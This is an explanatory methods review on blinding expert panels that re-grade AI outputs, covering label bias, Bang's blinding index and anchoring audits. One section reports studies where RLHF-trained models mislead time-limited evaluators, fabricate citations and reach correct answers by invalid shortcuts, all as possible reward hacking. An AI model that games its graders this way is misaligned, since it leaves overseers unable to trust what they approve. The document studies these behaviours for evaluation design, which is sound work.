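Language-model graders have been tested this way more often. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write ten short blog posts and then judge all 30. The posts carried their true authors' names, no names or one of two sets of false names. False names moved a model's share of votes for the best post by up to 50 percentage points. In general, the name "Claude" raised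 scores and the name "Gemini" lowered them. Claude, for example, gave its own posts 60% of its votes under their true name, but only 18% when they were labelled as Gemini's.

Ratings of coherence, informativeness and conciseness moved much less than the votes did, by at most 12 points out of 100. Votes can shift more than ratings because a vote records only which post came first. If three posts are about equally good, a small advantage for one name can decide every vote. Model names may therefore influence experts more when they choose between two models' outputs than when they score each output separately.

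The size of the effect may not hold elsewhere, because the experiment used only ten titles and three models that have since been superseded. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), a newer experiment, found a smaller shift in scores. Model judges gave matched texts an average of about 4.9 when the label attributed them to the judge itself, and 4.5 when it attributed them to another source. The text's actual source made almost no difference to the score.

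Labels that distinguish only between human and AI have mixed effects on model graders. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, 13 models chose the AI passage 29.8% of the time under true labels and 64.1% under swapped ones, a swing two and a half times the swing among human graders. When GPT-4's rule-breaking passage had a human label, the models chose it in 64% of runs instead of 29%. After the labels changed, the models switched their written arguments about rule-following to favour the other text in 30% of cases. A specific-sounding explanation therefore doesn't prove that the grader ignored the label.

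All the models in the *Label Effects* study also gave higher trust scores to answers labeled as human. But the three models that Nahar and colleagues tested on logical fallacies were largely unaffected by labels, unlike the people in the same study. Researchers who use a model as a grader should therefore test it on their own task, which they can do easily by swapping the names and having the model grade again.

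### Does removing the name hide the system?

Some expert evaluations do not hide the source from graders. In *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports*, evaluators knew which of two reports AI had helped to write, although the researchers acknowledge that they could have hidden this. Graders may still recognise the source when researchers hide it.

In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) compared answers from ChatGPT 3.5 and from physicians to 70 questions about drug treatment. They deleted giveaway phrases such as "I am an artificial intelligence" and showed each pair of answers in random order to three doctors. The doctors were not told who wrote each answer, but they recognised 98.6% to 100% of ChatGPT's answers. Length alone was a strong clue, as ChatGPT's answers had a median of 186 words and the physicians' had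 77.

The doctors preferred the physicians' answer to ChatGPT's in at least 97% of cases. They may have been right, since they found factual errors in 33% to 56% of ChatGPT's answers and in only 6% to 17% of the physicians'. But they knew the source when they looked for errors, so it is impossible to tell how much of that difference came from their expectations. The errors may also have helped them recognise ChatGPT.

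Recognition was less certain in a study of radiation oncology. *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model* (Dennstädt, Schmerder et al., 2025) collected answers to 50 clinical questions from three experts and a medical language model. Physicians then judged the answers and correctly identified the source of 78% of the experts' answers and 72% of the model's. Dennstädt and colleagues suspect that the physicians recognised the model by its style and longer answers. The physicians did not rate the model's answers significantly lower than the experts', so recognising a source does not always measurably lower its score.

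By contrast, the clinicians in the study by Franke Föyen and colleagues did no better than chance at guessing which answers GPT-4 had written. The researchers had told GPT-4 to imitate the newspaper's advice column, given it 20 earlier columns as examples, and removed obvious signs of AI writing such as bullet points. Whether graders can recognize AI answers thus depends on how the answers were produced and edited, and stating that graders were blinded is not enough to show that they could not tell which answers were AI-written.

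### Bang's blinding index

Clinical trials face a similar problem when patients guess whether they received the real treatment or a placebo. Researchers often measure it with Bang's blinding index, which they calculate separately for each group:

$$\text{BI} = \frac{\text{correct guesses} - \text{wrong guesses}}{\text{everyone asked, including those who answer "don't know"}}$$

If 20 graders guess which of two systems wrote an answer, and 11 are right, 5 are wrong and 4 don't know, the index is (11 − 5)/20, or 0.30. It is 1 if everyone guesses correctly, 0 if there are as many right guesses as wrong ones, and −1 if everyone is wrong. If a share $u$ of graders recognise the system and the rest guess at random, the expected share of right guesses is $u + (1-u)/2$ and the expected share of wrong ones is $(1-u)/2$. The difference is $u$, so the index estimates the share of graders who recognised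 the system.

"Don't know" answers count in the denominator but not in the numerator. According to *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes*, Bang's team preferred to give most weight to decisive answers because people who have a suspicion may still say "don't know" out of caution.

In *Confidence without consensus?*, Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026) gave eight urologists 60 medical abstracts, one written by humans and three by AI for each of 15 published studies. The urologists judged whether each abstract was by a person or an AI system, or answered "unsure". The published percentages imply the following counts.

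| Author of the abstract | Right | Wrong | Unsure | Bang's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 73 | 44 | 3 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67 | 51 | 2 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 59 | 57 | 4 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46 | 69 | 5 | −0.19 |

The cutoffs for interpreting these values are conventions, and they vary between studies. *Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes?* treats values between −0.2 and 0.2 as random guessing, so the human abstracts would count as unblinded. A brain-imaging trial, *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain's extended triple-network*, accepts values up to 0.30 as successful blinding, so the same abstracts would count as blinded.

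The urologists judged 62.4% of the human abstracts to be human work, but also 60.0% of Claude's. The index of 0.24 for human abstracts therefore reflects a general tendency to guess "human" more than an ability to recognise human writing. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* proposes using the difference between two groups' percentages. The difference from human abstracts is 2.4 points for Claude and 19.2 points for GPT-5.5, since the urologists judged only 43.2% of GPT-5.5's abstracts to be human work.

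This difference also gives a rough idea of how much bias remains after the names are removed. If a guess affects a grader's score exactly as a label would, and "don't know" has no effect, the share of the bias that remains equals the difference in guesses. All of it remains if every grader recognises the source, and none remains if graders guess "human" equally often for both sources. For Dennstädt and colleagues' physicians, who took 78% of the experts' answers and 28% of the model's for human work, half of the bias would remain. For the urologists, about a fifth would remain when comparing people with GPT-5.5, and almost none when comparing people with Claude. A guess probably influences a grader less than a label does, so these shares are more likely to be too high than too low.

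The same blinding procedure can work for one model and fail for another, so a panel should calculate the index separately for each model it compares. It cannot rely on experts' own sense of whether they recognised an author. The urologists who felt confident in their guesses were no more accurate, and they hardly agreed on which abstracts were by AI.

When a study compares two models, it is more useful to ask graders which model wrote the output than whether a person or an AI system did. An index of zero means random guessing only when there are two possible answers. If graders choose among three models at random, a third of their guesses are right and two thirds are wrong, which gives an index of −0.33.

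A high index also does not prove that recognition influenced the scores. Graders may guess that the weaker model wrote an answer because they have already found a serious error in it. Asking for a guess makes graders think about the source, which may have affected the workers in Zhu and colleagues' study who saw no labels, since they guessed before they chose. In *Can artificial intelligence create human touch in medical writing?*, the researcher avoided this by not telling eight experienced physicians that the study was about ChatGPT. Re-graders of model outputs will almost certainly know that AI is involved, but they can grade the answers before they are asked to guess.

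### What does uniform formatting repair?

Putting all outputs in the same font and layout removes clues to their source, such as bullet points, headings and a company's usual text formatting. Hack and colleagues gave every abstract the same four section headings because headings vary between journals. Ben Shitrit and colleagues went further in their blinded stage by also giving all the answers a similar length and language style.

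Leaving out formatting is unlikely to fully hide which system wrote an answer, since the classifier that Sun, Yin and colleagues trained still recognised most texts that models had written without formatting. Length is also hard to control by instruction. Hack and colleagues asked the models for no more than 250 words, but 35 of the 45 AI abstracts were longer.

Rewriting the text can hide more, but the expert then grades something the first rater never saw. If an editor cuts the sentence containing the mistake, the expert will rightly approve the new version, and the rater's approval of the original will no longer count as a false positive. Changing "this drug may interact with alcohol" to "this drug interacts with alcohol" alters the claim. Editing can also add mistakes, particularly if a language model does it.

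Changes in style alone can affect the grade. In Kapadia and colleagues' experiment, people who saw no authorship labels rated the expert-style advice higher than the AI-style advice on eight of the ten qualities, by up to 0.60 standard deviations, although the facts and the recommendation were the same. If experts are equally susceptible, a panel that leaves the style alone may repeat the rater's mistake of rewarding it. If the panel removes the style, its verdicts cover what the answer claims but not how clearly or misleadingly the model presented it.

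## What have studies of models that exploit human feedback hidden from their graders?

Studies of feedback exploitation test whether training a model on human approval teaches it to win approval without being right. Researchers usually compare one model before and after training, so a grader who knows which version wrote an answer might favour the newer one, or mark it down because she suspects a trick. Expert re-graders could also distort the comparison by copying raters' approvals more often for one version than the other. Wen and colleagues avoided both problems. The second did not arise because they needed no re-graders.

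### How did Wen and colleagues blind their evaluators?

Evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. The researchers assigned questions at random. They never showed an evaluator the same question twice, in case she judged it better the second time. This rule also stopped her verdict on one version from influencing her verdict on the other.

The gold labels came from untimed readers and automatic tests. They existed before the models had produced anything, so they could not have been copied from the evaluators' verdicts.

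| False positive rate of evaluators | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

False positives rose by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programs. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Each reading question offered two answers, so both versions chose the same wrong one and only their arguments for it differed. Harder questions or more tempting wrong answers therefore cannot explain the rise on reading questions.

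The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators with one reading model, 76% with the other and 90% with the programs, so a few gullible people cannot explain the increase. Evaluators also did not put in less effort after the models were trained. They used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after the models' training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

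Evaluators could see the model's answer, argument and assured tone, because the study was about whether such things mislead people. They entered their own confidence but saw no confidence figure from the model. They might also have noticed a difference in style, since the trained model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, but they would still not have known which style came from the trained model. The paper does not report asking them to guess the source.

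The researchers also screened evaluators during a practice phase. They hired 45 people for the reading task and kept 35, removing those with very low accuracy and particularly those who simply agreed with the model's arguments. Unscreened raters might be easier to mislead than these results suggest.

### What has been found since 2024?

The models in that study had about 7 billion parameters and were far weaker than those in use in late 2026, so its percentages should not be applied to current systems. Two later studies looked at related behaviour, but neither measured whether people with limited time were misled.

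Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, studied invented references, which seem as convincing as real ones to anyone who does not look them up. Twelve versions of three open models, from the raw model to the final release, answered 900 questions. On questions about obscure but real sources, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% for the raw models to 56.7% for the final releases.

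This supports Wen and colleagues' result less than it seems to. Most of the rise had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning, when the model imitates example answers and earns no reward for approval. The raw models also seldom cited anything. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking, which means scoring high on a measure without having the quality it stands for, is possible but unproven, because ordinary instruction-following could explain the same results.

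In the study's original procedure, a program looked up each citation in scholarly and legal databases, and a language model with web search rechecked those the program had classified as fabricated or unverifiable. The procedure accepted every citation classified as real without a recheck. In the copying model's terms, the copying share was 1 for acceptances and lower for the other verdicts, which the procedure kept only when the language model could not settle the matter. Naboulsi found that accepting the program's "real" verdicts unchecked was unsafe and had 6,852 more citations rechecked.

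| Trained models' answers with a fabricated citation | Acceptances not rechecked | Acceptances rechecked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 31.7% | 34.2% |
| Prompt that asks for citations | 57.2% | 73.7% |

If the rechecked figures are right, the unchecked acceptances had hidden about 7% of the bad answers under the ordinary prompt and 22% when the prompt asked for citations. Rechecking raised the measured effect of asking for citations from 25.5 points to 39.5. Unequal copying shares produce this kind of distortion. However, the language model sometimes failed to confirm real works when its web search worked poorly, so the rechecked figures may be too high. The only human check on the model was one person's blind labels.

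*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models on science and mathematics problems. It looked for correct answers reached by a shortcut, such as guessing or trying numbers until one fitted, instead of a valid derivation. Depending on the model, these made up 8.2% to 44.1% of the answers credited as correct. A grader who checks only the final answer would approve all of them. The study did not test whether training on human approval causes models to take these shortcuts.

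### How do 2026 studies blind their graders?

To check their automatic judge, Ren and colleagues had 21 experts with PhDs label 300 solutions as hacked or clean. The researchers chose the solutions partly by a machine's earlier verdict, so that both kinds would be well represented, and then "shuffled and blinded" them. Their methods section does not list the cues they hid. Without shuffling, experts who received all the flagged solutions together could have inferred the machine's verdict.

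Only one expert labelled each solution, and later reviewed their own labels for mistakes. This review may have caught slips, but it was not an independent judgement. The researchers also blinded the automatic judge, which saw neither the reference answer nor whether the model's final answer was correct. Otherwise it might have treated every wrong answer as a hack.

Similar totals are poor evidence that the judge is accurate. It flagged 32.4% of solutions and the experts flagged 35.2%, but it found only 61% of those the experts had flagged, so about a third of its flags were on solutions the experts considered clean. Ren and colleagues describe their published rates as lower bounds because the judge misses so many hacks, but false flags offset most of the misses in this sample and could outnumber them where hacks are rare.

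*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's answers before and after training with automatic rewards. For each of 150 prompts, three non-experts saw one answer from each version, in random order and without names. By majority vote, they preferred the trained model's answer in 50.7% of cases and the original's in 8.7%, and called the rest ties.

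This blinding removes the influence of a label, but the result does not show that the trained model was right more often, because the graders chose the answer they thought better and no gold label recorded whether it was correct. In Wen and colleagues' study, blinded people also approved of the trained model's answers more often, though the answers were hardly more correct. Weng and colleagues treat their comparison only as a small supplementary check. They recruited the graders internally and do not report whether the graders knew what result the team expected.

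In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026), four language models explained what individual parts of small neural networks do, and two graduate students graded the explanations. The graders saw the models labelled "Agent A", "Agent B" and so on, and the researchers reshuffled these labels so that a grader could not learn that "Agent A" was usually good. The graders also saw the correct description of each part beside the model's.

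The students agreed closely on whether the descriptions were right (kappa 0.83). They agreed much less (0.37) on whether a model's planned experiment was a sound test of its idea, a question that had no reference answer. Judging an experiment is also harder, so the lack of a reference answer may explain only part of the gap.

Unlike a first-round verdict, a reference answer gives graders the right answer without revealing what anyone thought of the output. A wrong reference answer can still mislead every grader at once. That risk was small here because the researchers derived the descriptions from the programs used to build the networks. On a panel without such a source, the reference answer might be just another expert's opinion.

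In *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026), annotators decided what short texts for the language-learning company Duolingo revealed about their speakers, for example whether a speaker was an adult or a vegetarian. To avoid anchoring, the team showed annotators a language model's labels only after they had made their own judgement, citing two of the experiments on pre-filled labels described earlier.

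A senior expert then audited some items at random and reviewed selected cases in which the annotator and the model disagreed. If a case remained ambiguous, the annotator's label stood. The procedure protects the annotator's first judgement from the model, but the senior expert's review is not blinded in the same way. An expert who receives a disagreement knows that two different answers have already been given, and the rule for ambiguous cases favours the annotator's.

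Reviewing only disagreements can also inflate the model's score. Suppose an annotator and a model agree on 80 of 100 yes-or-no labels, and the expert sides with the model on 8 of the other 20. The model now matches 88 of the final labels. Its score could not have fallen below 80, because nobody reviewed the 80 labels on which the annotator and the model agreed, and both might have been wrong on some of those. The random audits are essential because only they can uncover these shared mistakes.

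### Which cues do researchers report hiding?

In the table, "not reported" means the paper's main description of its grading does not mention the cue, and "unclear" means it mentions blinding only in general terms.

| Study | Graders | Model's name | Training stage | First-round or machine verdict | Model's confidence | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 35 readers, 10 students | Hidden | Hidden | None existed | No figure, tone visible | Not reported |
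| Weng and colleagues | 3 non-experts | Hidden | Hidden | Not reported | Tone visible | Not reported |
| Khan and colleagues | 2 graduate students | Hidden | Does not apply | Not reported | Tone visible | Not reported |
| Ren and colleagues | 21 PhD experts | Unclear | Does not apply | Unclear | Tone visible | Partly evident from the labels |
| Gao and colleagues | One annotator per language, senior expert | Not reported | Does not apply | Machine's label hidden until first judgement | Not reported | Not reported |

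In four of the five studies, people graded model outputs. Three of those four explicitly hid which model had written each output, and the fourth probably did too. Only one of the five clearly reports hiding an earlier verdict, which came from a machine. It is unclear from the main account of that study's relabelling whether annotators could see the labels that people had given the same texts years before.

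The other graders may not have seen a verdict, even though their studies do not report hiding one. Weng and colleagues and Khan and colleagues also used automatic judges, and their descriptions of what graders saw on screen do not include the judges' scores. Neither paper states explicitly that the scores were hidden. The five studies all describe their grading in some detail, so they are not a fair sample of the field and cannot show how common any of these practices is.

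Two older studies partly fit the pattern. The OpenAI study of critiques hid whether a person or a model had written each critique, but showed graders a description of a known bug. In Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo's study of assertive answers, the authors did the careful annotation themselves, so they knew what the study was testing. None of these studies compared experts who could see a human rater's verdict on a model's output with experts who could not. Estimates of how often such experts copy the verdict therefore still have to come from studies of mammograms, biopsies and exam scripts.

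### Do raters notice when someone swaps their own verdict?

People's own earlier verdicts can also influence them, even when the record of those verdicts is false. Psychologists call it choice blindness when people fail to notice that someone has swapped their choice for another. In the original experiments, people chose between photographs of faces, and most then defended a choice they had not made.

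In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated this with the kind of judgement developers use for RLHF. Fifty people recruited online read pairs of AI responses and chose the better one in each pair. A second page then showed them the chosen response and asked them to justify their choice. In four of each person's trials, the page instead showed the rejected response, under a heading that labelled it as the one they had selected.

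Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps (95% interval 86.2% to 94.2%). Thirty-nine of the 50 participants noticed none of their four swaps, so the other 11 caught all 18 of the detected swaps, or about 41% of the 44 they saw. Because detection varied so much between people, the published interval, which treats the swaps as independent, is probably too narrow. Another nine participants described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards, although they had not reported any swap when it happened.

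Participants' justifications for undetected swaps were about as long as those for their real choices and took about as long to write. One participant had chosen a response that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other response, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate. Some other justifications matched the original choice, so those participants remembered part of it even though they did not object to the swap.

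The 91% is not an error rate for preference data, because annotation software does not normally swap people's choices and participants had already made their original choice when the false page appeared. They also saw only one response on that page, whereas a re-grader can usually compare the verdict with the whole item. The result is more relevant to panels that ask raters to confirm or explain their recorded labels. A rater may accept a label that was entered by mistake, and a fluent explanation is poor evidence that she ever held the view. The result also fits Ghafouri and colleagues' argument that many ratings do not express a settled preference.

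Wu ran a similar test on 15 language models, telling each one that it had preferred the response it had rejected. With the model's original reasoning still in the conversation, nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4.1% to 33.0%. Without that reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Open pressure was much more effective than a calm false statement. When the prompt correctly stated the model's choice but pushed it to change it, the median model did so 91.4% of the time.

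Models accepted the false claim more readily when their original preference had been weak. Wu also found that errors on close calls do the most damage in training. Reversing a random 10% of preference labels lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 points, a drop that an ordinary quality check could easily miss. Reversing 30% of the labels left most of the reward model's signal intact when the pairs were clear-cut, but nearly destroyed it when they were close. If people are also most suggestible about close calls, a modest number of swayed labels could do more harm than the same number of random mistakes.

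## How should a re-grading panel be blinded, and when should it see the first verdict?

A team that wants to find out how often raters are wrong needs experts who judge without knowing what the raters decided. If the team only wants the most accurate label for each output, an expert can use anything that helps, including a rater's comments. The four main designs differ in how much of the first judgement the expert sees and when.

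### Four designs

In the fully blinded design, the expert never sees an earlier verdict. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used one annotator's blind labels to check part of ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that an earlier classifier could not identify. The annotator judged 41% of the labels wrong, and Guo raised the estimate to 57% to allow for wrong labels the annotator had missed. If the annotator almost never rejected a correct label, they caught about 72% of the wrong ones (41/57). A panel can estimate how many errors it misses by including some outputs whose correctness is known, and correct its error rate with the earlier formula, $e = (m-s)/(d-s)$.

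The second design shows the expert competing labels but hides who gave them. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets. Five crowdworkers then independently checked each flagged item. They saw the existing label and the algorithm's alternative in random order, without being told where either came from, and could choose either, both or neither. The existing label was kept if at least three workers agreed that it applied. On average across the datasets, 51% of the flagged labels failed this test.

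Hiding the sources prevents deference, but the options can still influence the answer. Experts reviewed some of the same ImageNet images on a similar form, spending 67 seconds on each label, compared with 5 for the crowdworkers. Both groups found errors in about 42% of the flagged images. However, the experts decided that neither label fitted 10.6% of the images, compared with 6.4% for the crowdworkers, perhaps because the experts more often knew a better label. For example, the crowdworkers got one image wrong that was labelled "tick" and for which the algorithm suggested "scorpion". It shows a camel spider, which is neither.

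If raters can only call an output right or wrong, showing an expert both options reveals nothing about the first verdict, so it has the same effect as full blinding. Showing both becomes useful when raters have given different answers or reasons. For example, one rater may have written that an answer misquotes its source, and another that the quotation is accurate. The expert can check both claims without knowing which came from the rater under study.

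In the judge-first design, the expert records her own answer, then sees the earlier one and records a second answer. GPQA, a 2023 set of difficult science questions, was checked in roughly this way. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts who had or were pursuing a PhD in the field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they identified in retrospect. The 65% measures how often experts working alone reached the official answer. The 74% allows for their oversights but may be too high, because an official answer can seem more convincing than it should.

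GPQA also has a harder subset of questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. This filter would have been of little use if the experts had seen the official answers before answering.

The fourth design is fully informed review, in which the expert starts from the first judgement and edits it. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) tested it in *MQM Re-Annotation* with professional translators who mark errors in machine translations. Each reviewer received a translation with errors already marked and could keep, change or delete the marks, or add new ones. Reviewers did not know whether the marks came from their own first attempt, a colleague or an automatic system.

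| Design | What it protects | What it costs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully blinded | The expert's independence from the first verdict | Anything useful the first rater noticed | Guo |
| Competing labels without sources | Independence from the reputation of whoever gave each label | Answers outside the options become less likely | Northcutt and colleagues |
| Judge first, then see the verdict | A blinded answer, plus a chance to correct oversights | Extra time, and a second answer that is not independent | GPQA |
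| Fully informed | The first rater's observations | A sound measure of the first rater's errors | Riley and colleagues |

### Linear sequential unmasking

Forensic scientists have worked out detailed rules for judging evidence before seeing information that could sway them. *Sequential Unmasking*, a 2008 proposal, was meant for DNA analysts, who often have to interpret ambiguous samples. The examiner studies and documents the crime-scene evidence before seeing the suspect's sample. She may revise her analysis afterwards as often as she likes, provided she records each change.

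Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, argued that this was too permissive, since recording a change makes bias easier to spot but does not prevent it. Their version, linear sequential unmasking, also limits changes. A laboratory could cap the number of changes, or let examiners add to the first analysis but not delete from it. Alternatively, examiners could state their confidence in each judgement before seeing the suspect's sample. They could then revise tentative judgements fairly freely, but the laboratory would either forbid changes to confident ones or require a blind review by another examiner. The proposal is a short letter and reports no trial of the procedure.

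The rule about confidence suits a re-grading panel best. If an expert was sure that an answer was wrong and changes her mind after seeing that a rater approved it, a second blinded expert should look at the answer. The rule against deletions would be risky for experts who list the errors in a long answer, because after seeing the first verdict they could add errors to their lists but not remove any.

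A fingerprint examiner eventually has to see the suspect's print, because her task is to compare it with the one from the crime scene, but a re-grader can judge an answer without ever learning the first verdict. That verdict is more like a suspect's criminal record, which *Biased and Biasing*, a later account of bias in the justice system, recommends hiding from fingerprint examiners altogether. A reference answer is closer to the suspect's print, and an expert could work out her own answer before reading the reference.

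An expanded version of the method also sets the order in which examiners see the remaining information. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, they should begin with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. For a re-grader, that could mean reading the output and its source documents first, then the results of any automatic tests. The rater's comments, if she sees them at all, should come next, and the verdict last.

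*Decision-making at the crime scene*, a literature review, finds it unclear how investigators could follow this order at a real crime scene. A re-grading panel can follow it more easily because its software controls what appears on the screen.

### When is it useful to show the first verdict?

The best argument for showing the first judgement is that the first reader may have noticed something the second would miss. Riley and colleagues found that reviewers given the earlier list of errors added many to it and deleted some. The ranges below cover their two language pairs, Chinese to English and English to German.

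| Source of the existing marks | Kept unchanged | Deleted | New marks, as a share of existing ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's own first attempt | 81–83% | 10–11% | 30–41% |
| A colleague | 62–67% | 21–25% | 55–59% |
| An automatic system | 48% | 25–29% | 174–202% |

These figures do not show whether the revised marks were better. Two reviewers could agree just because they had started from the same marks, so Riley and colleagues compared reviews that shared no translator, either as reviewer or as the source of the earlier marks. On a scale where 1 means identical marks, agreement for Chinese was 0.31 between first attempts and 0.36 between reviews. For German, it was 0.32 between first attempts and 0.39 between reviews.

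Part of this gain came from looking twice, since translators who reviewed their own marks also agreed more with others. But in six of the eight relevant comparisons, reviewing a colleague's marks raised agreement more than reviewing one's own. Higher agreement between separate groups is fairly good evidence of better marks, though both groups could still make the same mistakes.

A model's suggestions can also help annotators notice what they missed. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) describes a case study of difficult ImageNet images on which GPT-4o's predictions differed from trained annotators' labels. When the annotators saw the predictions, they accepted them or added them to their own labels about half the time. The project then gave annotators such predictions as an optional reference for a second pass. That is reasonable for correcting a dataset, but annotators who saw the model's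 answer while judging their own labels may have accepted some wrong predictions.

There are also two practical reasons to show reviewers the first verdict. New experts can learn from a colleague's decisions, as de Vries and colleagues suggested for breast screening. Reviewers who see the first verdict also leave fewer disputes to settle, as the exam experiments showed.

All these reasons can apply when the aim is to correct individual labels. If a rater's comment helps an expert find a real mistake, the label improves, no matter who found the mistake first. But the first rater has to be good enough for this help to outweigh the harm from experts copying wrong verdicts, which is doubtful for raters with three minutes per answer.

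These reasons for showing experts the first verdict don't hold when the aim is to measure raters' errors. Any disputes avoided by showing it are disagreements the team was trying to count, so the team loses data. New experts can train on separate practice items instead.

*Biased and Biasing* describes an April 2024 court ruling in Multnomah County, Oregon. The court excluded evidence that a second firearms examiner had verified the first one's conclusions, because the second examiner had known them before starting.

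A team that wants both accurate labels and a measure of rater error can have its experts judge each item before and after they see the first verdict. It should calculate the error rates from the blinded answers and correct the dataset with the later ones. If it calculated the error rates from the corrected labels, the rater's verdict would influence the labels used to score that rater.

Experts can also discuss cases after giving their blinded answers, as Kerr and colleagues proposed for skin biopsies. At least two of the ImageNet experts first judged each image separately, and they agreed on 77% of the images. All the experts then reviewed the remaining 23% together until they reached a consensus.

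### A protocol for a blinded panel

The following steps are for a panel that measures raters' errors.

1. Strip names and metadata. Remove the model's name, the rater's name, the verdict, the comments and any machine score. Give each output a random identifier, since a sequence of numbers can reveal which batch it came from. Whoever keeps the key should not grade. *Biased and Biasing* recommends a similar separation for crime laboratories, where the person who collects fingerprints at a scene should not be the one who compares them.

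2. Make the formats uniform. Use the same font and layout for every output, but leave the wording alone, because the expert has to judge the text that the rater judged.

3. Mix in outputs that the first raters rejected. If the queue contains only accepted outputs, every expert knows the first verdict. Forensic laboratories can use a related method, the evidence line-up, which *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes. The examiner has to match a trace to the right sample among several that include decoys.

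4. Randomise the order, separately for each expert. Mix the models and the raters, so that nobody grades one rater's work in a block. Avoid giving an expert two models' answers to the same question, as Wen and colleagues did, because her verdict on the first could affect the second.

5. Lock the blinded judgement before any reveal. The software should save the expert's verdict, her confidence and the place where she found an error, and then prevent changes to that record. "Right" and "wrong" should take equally many clicks, since the participants in *Bias in the Loop* rejected fewer figures when a rejection took more work. If the panel will see the first verdicts later, it should finish the whole set first. Showing them after each item would teach experts what the raters tend to approve.

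6. Ask the experts to guess the source once they have finished grading, and calculate Bang's blinding index for each model. They can also guess the first verdicts. An expert will often guess these correctly by assuming that the rater agreed with her, so only a better result than that suggests a leak.

7. Report what the panel could not see. Name each cue, state when any of them became visible and give the results of the guesses. If experts were blinded for only some of the error rates, say which ones.

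The third step affects the arithmetic. Suppose raters accepted 800 outputs and rejected 200, and the team sends 200 of each to the panel. The experts mark 40 of the accepted outputs and 150 of the rejected ones as wrong. The false positive rate in the sample is 40/190, or 21%. But each accepted output in the sample stands for four, so the correct rate is

$$\frac{4 \times 40}{4 \times 40 + 150} = 52\%$$

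Re-grading only the suspected items can also miss most of the errors. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 6% of ImageNet's validation labels were wrong when they counted only errors among flagged images. Their experts then checked a random sample of the unflagged images and found errors in 16% of the sample. Because 89% of the images were unflagged, this added about 14 percentage points and raised the estimate to 20%.

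### An audit that measures anchoring

A panel can also estimate its own copying share by showing its experts the first verdict from the start on a random subset of the outputs and hiding it on the rest.

Comparing an expert's answers before and after she sees the first verdict is not a substitute. Committing to an answer may make her harder to sway, so the comparison could understate how much she would copy if she saw the verdict before answering.

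Some of the visible verdicts should be deliberately wrong. The team can create these by attaching the opposite verdict to outputs whose correctness is already known. The blinded group needs the same kind of outputs, with the same false verdicts recorded but hidden. The team should tell experts beforehand that some of the verdicts they see may be wrong, as real verdicts may be too. It must not count the planted verdicts as rater errors.

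Riley and colleagues tested whether reviewers would keep false marks. They marked random stretches of one or two words as major errors, avoiding anything that any of three translators had marked. Reviewers kept an average of 12.8% of these false marks unchanged for Chinese and 24.8% for German. The researchers had expected them to keep almost none. If a blinded translator would never have made such marks, these percentages measure how often reviewers copied the marks they were shown.

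The averages hide large differences between reviewers. The median reviewer kept 8.8% of the false marks for Chinese and 13.5% for German, but one German reviewer kept 78.8%. An audit should therefore report a figure for each expert. A panel could exclude someone who accepts most planted errors, provided it sets the rule in advance.

Random verdicts are probably easier to reject than a rater's real mistakes, so a planted verdict should be a believable mistake, such as approving a fluent answer with one wrong date. Otherwise a panel could pass the audit and still copy plausible errors.

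### How many outputs does the audit need?

Let $p_1$ be the disagreement rate with the verdict hidden, $p_2$ the rate with it visible, and $\bar{p}$ their average. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% two-sided significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

outputs, if all the judgements are independent. The first two rows below use the rates from the English breast screening data and the Classical Greek scripts. The other two are invented.

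| Situation | Verdict hidden | Verdict visible | Copying share | Outputs per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First readers' recalls | 38.6% | 33.0% | 0.15 | 1,150 |
| Exam marks that differ from the first mark | 83% | 50% | 0.40 | 31 |
| Ordinary verdicts on model outputs | 20% | 17% | 0.15 | 2,630 |
| Planted wrong verdicts | 90% | 76.5% | 0.15 | 120 |

The last two rows have the same copying share, but planted verdicts cut the number of outputs needed by a factor of more than twenty. When most first verdicts are right, experts seldom disagree with them, so copying prevents few disagreements. Nearly every copied judgement can be detected when the planted verdict is wrong.

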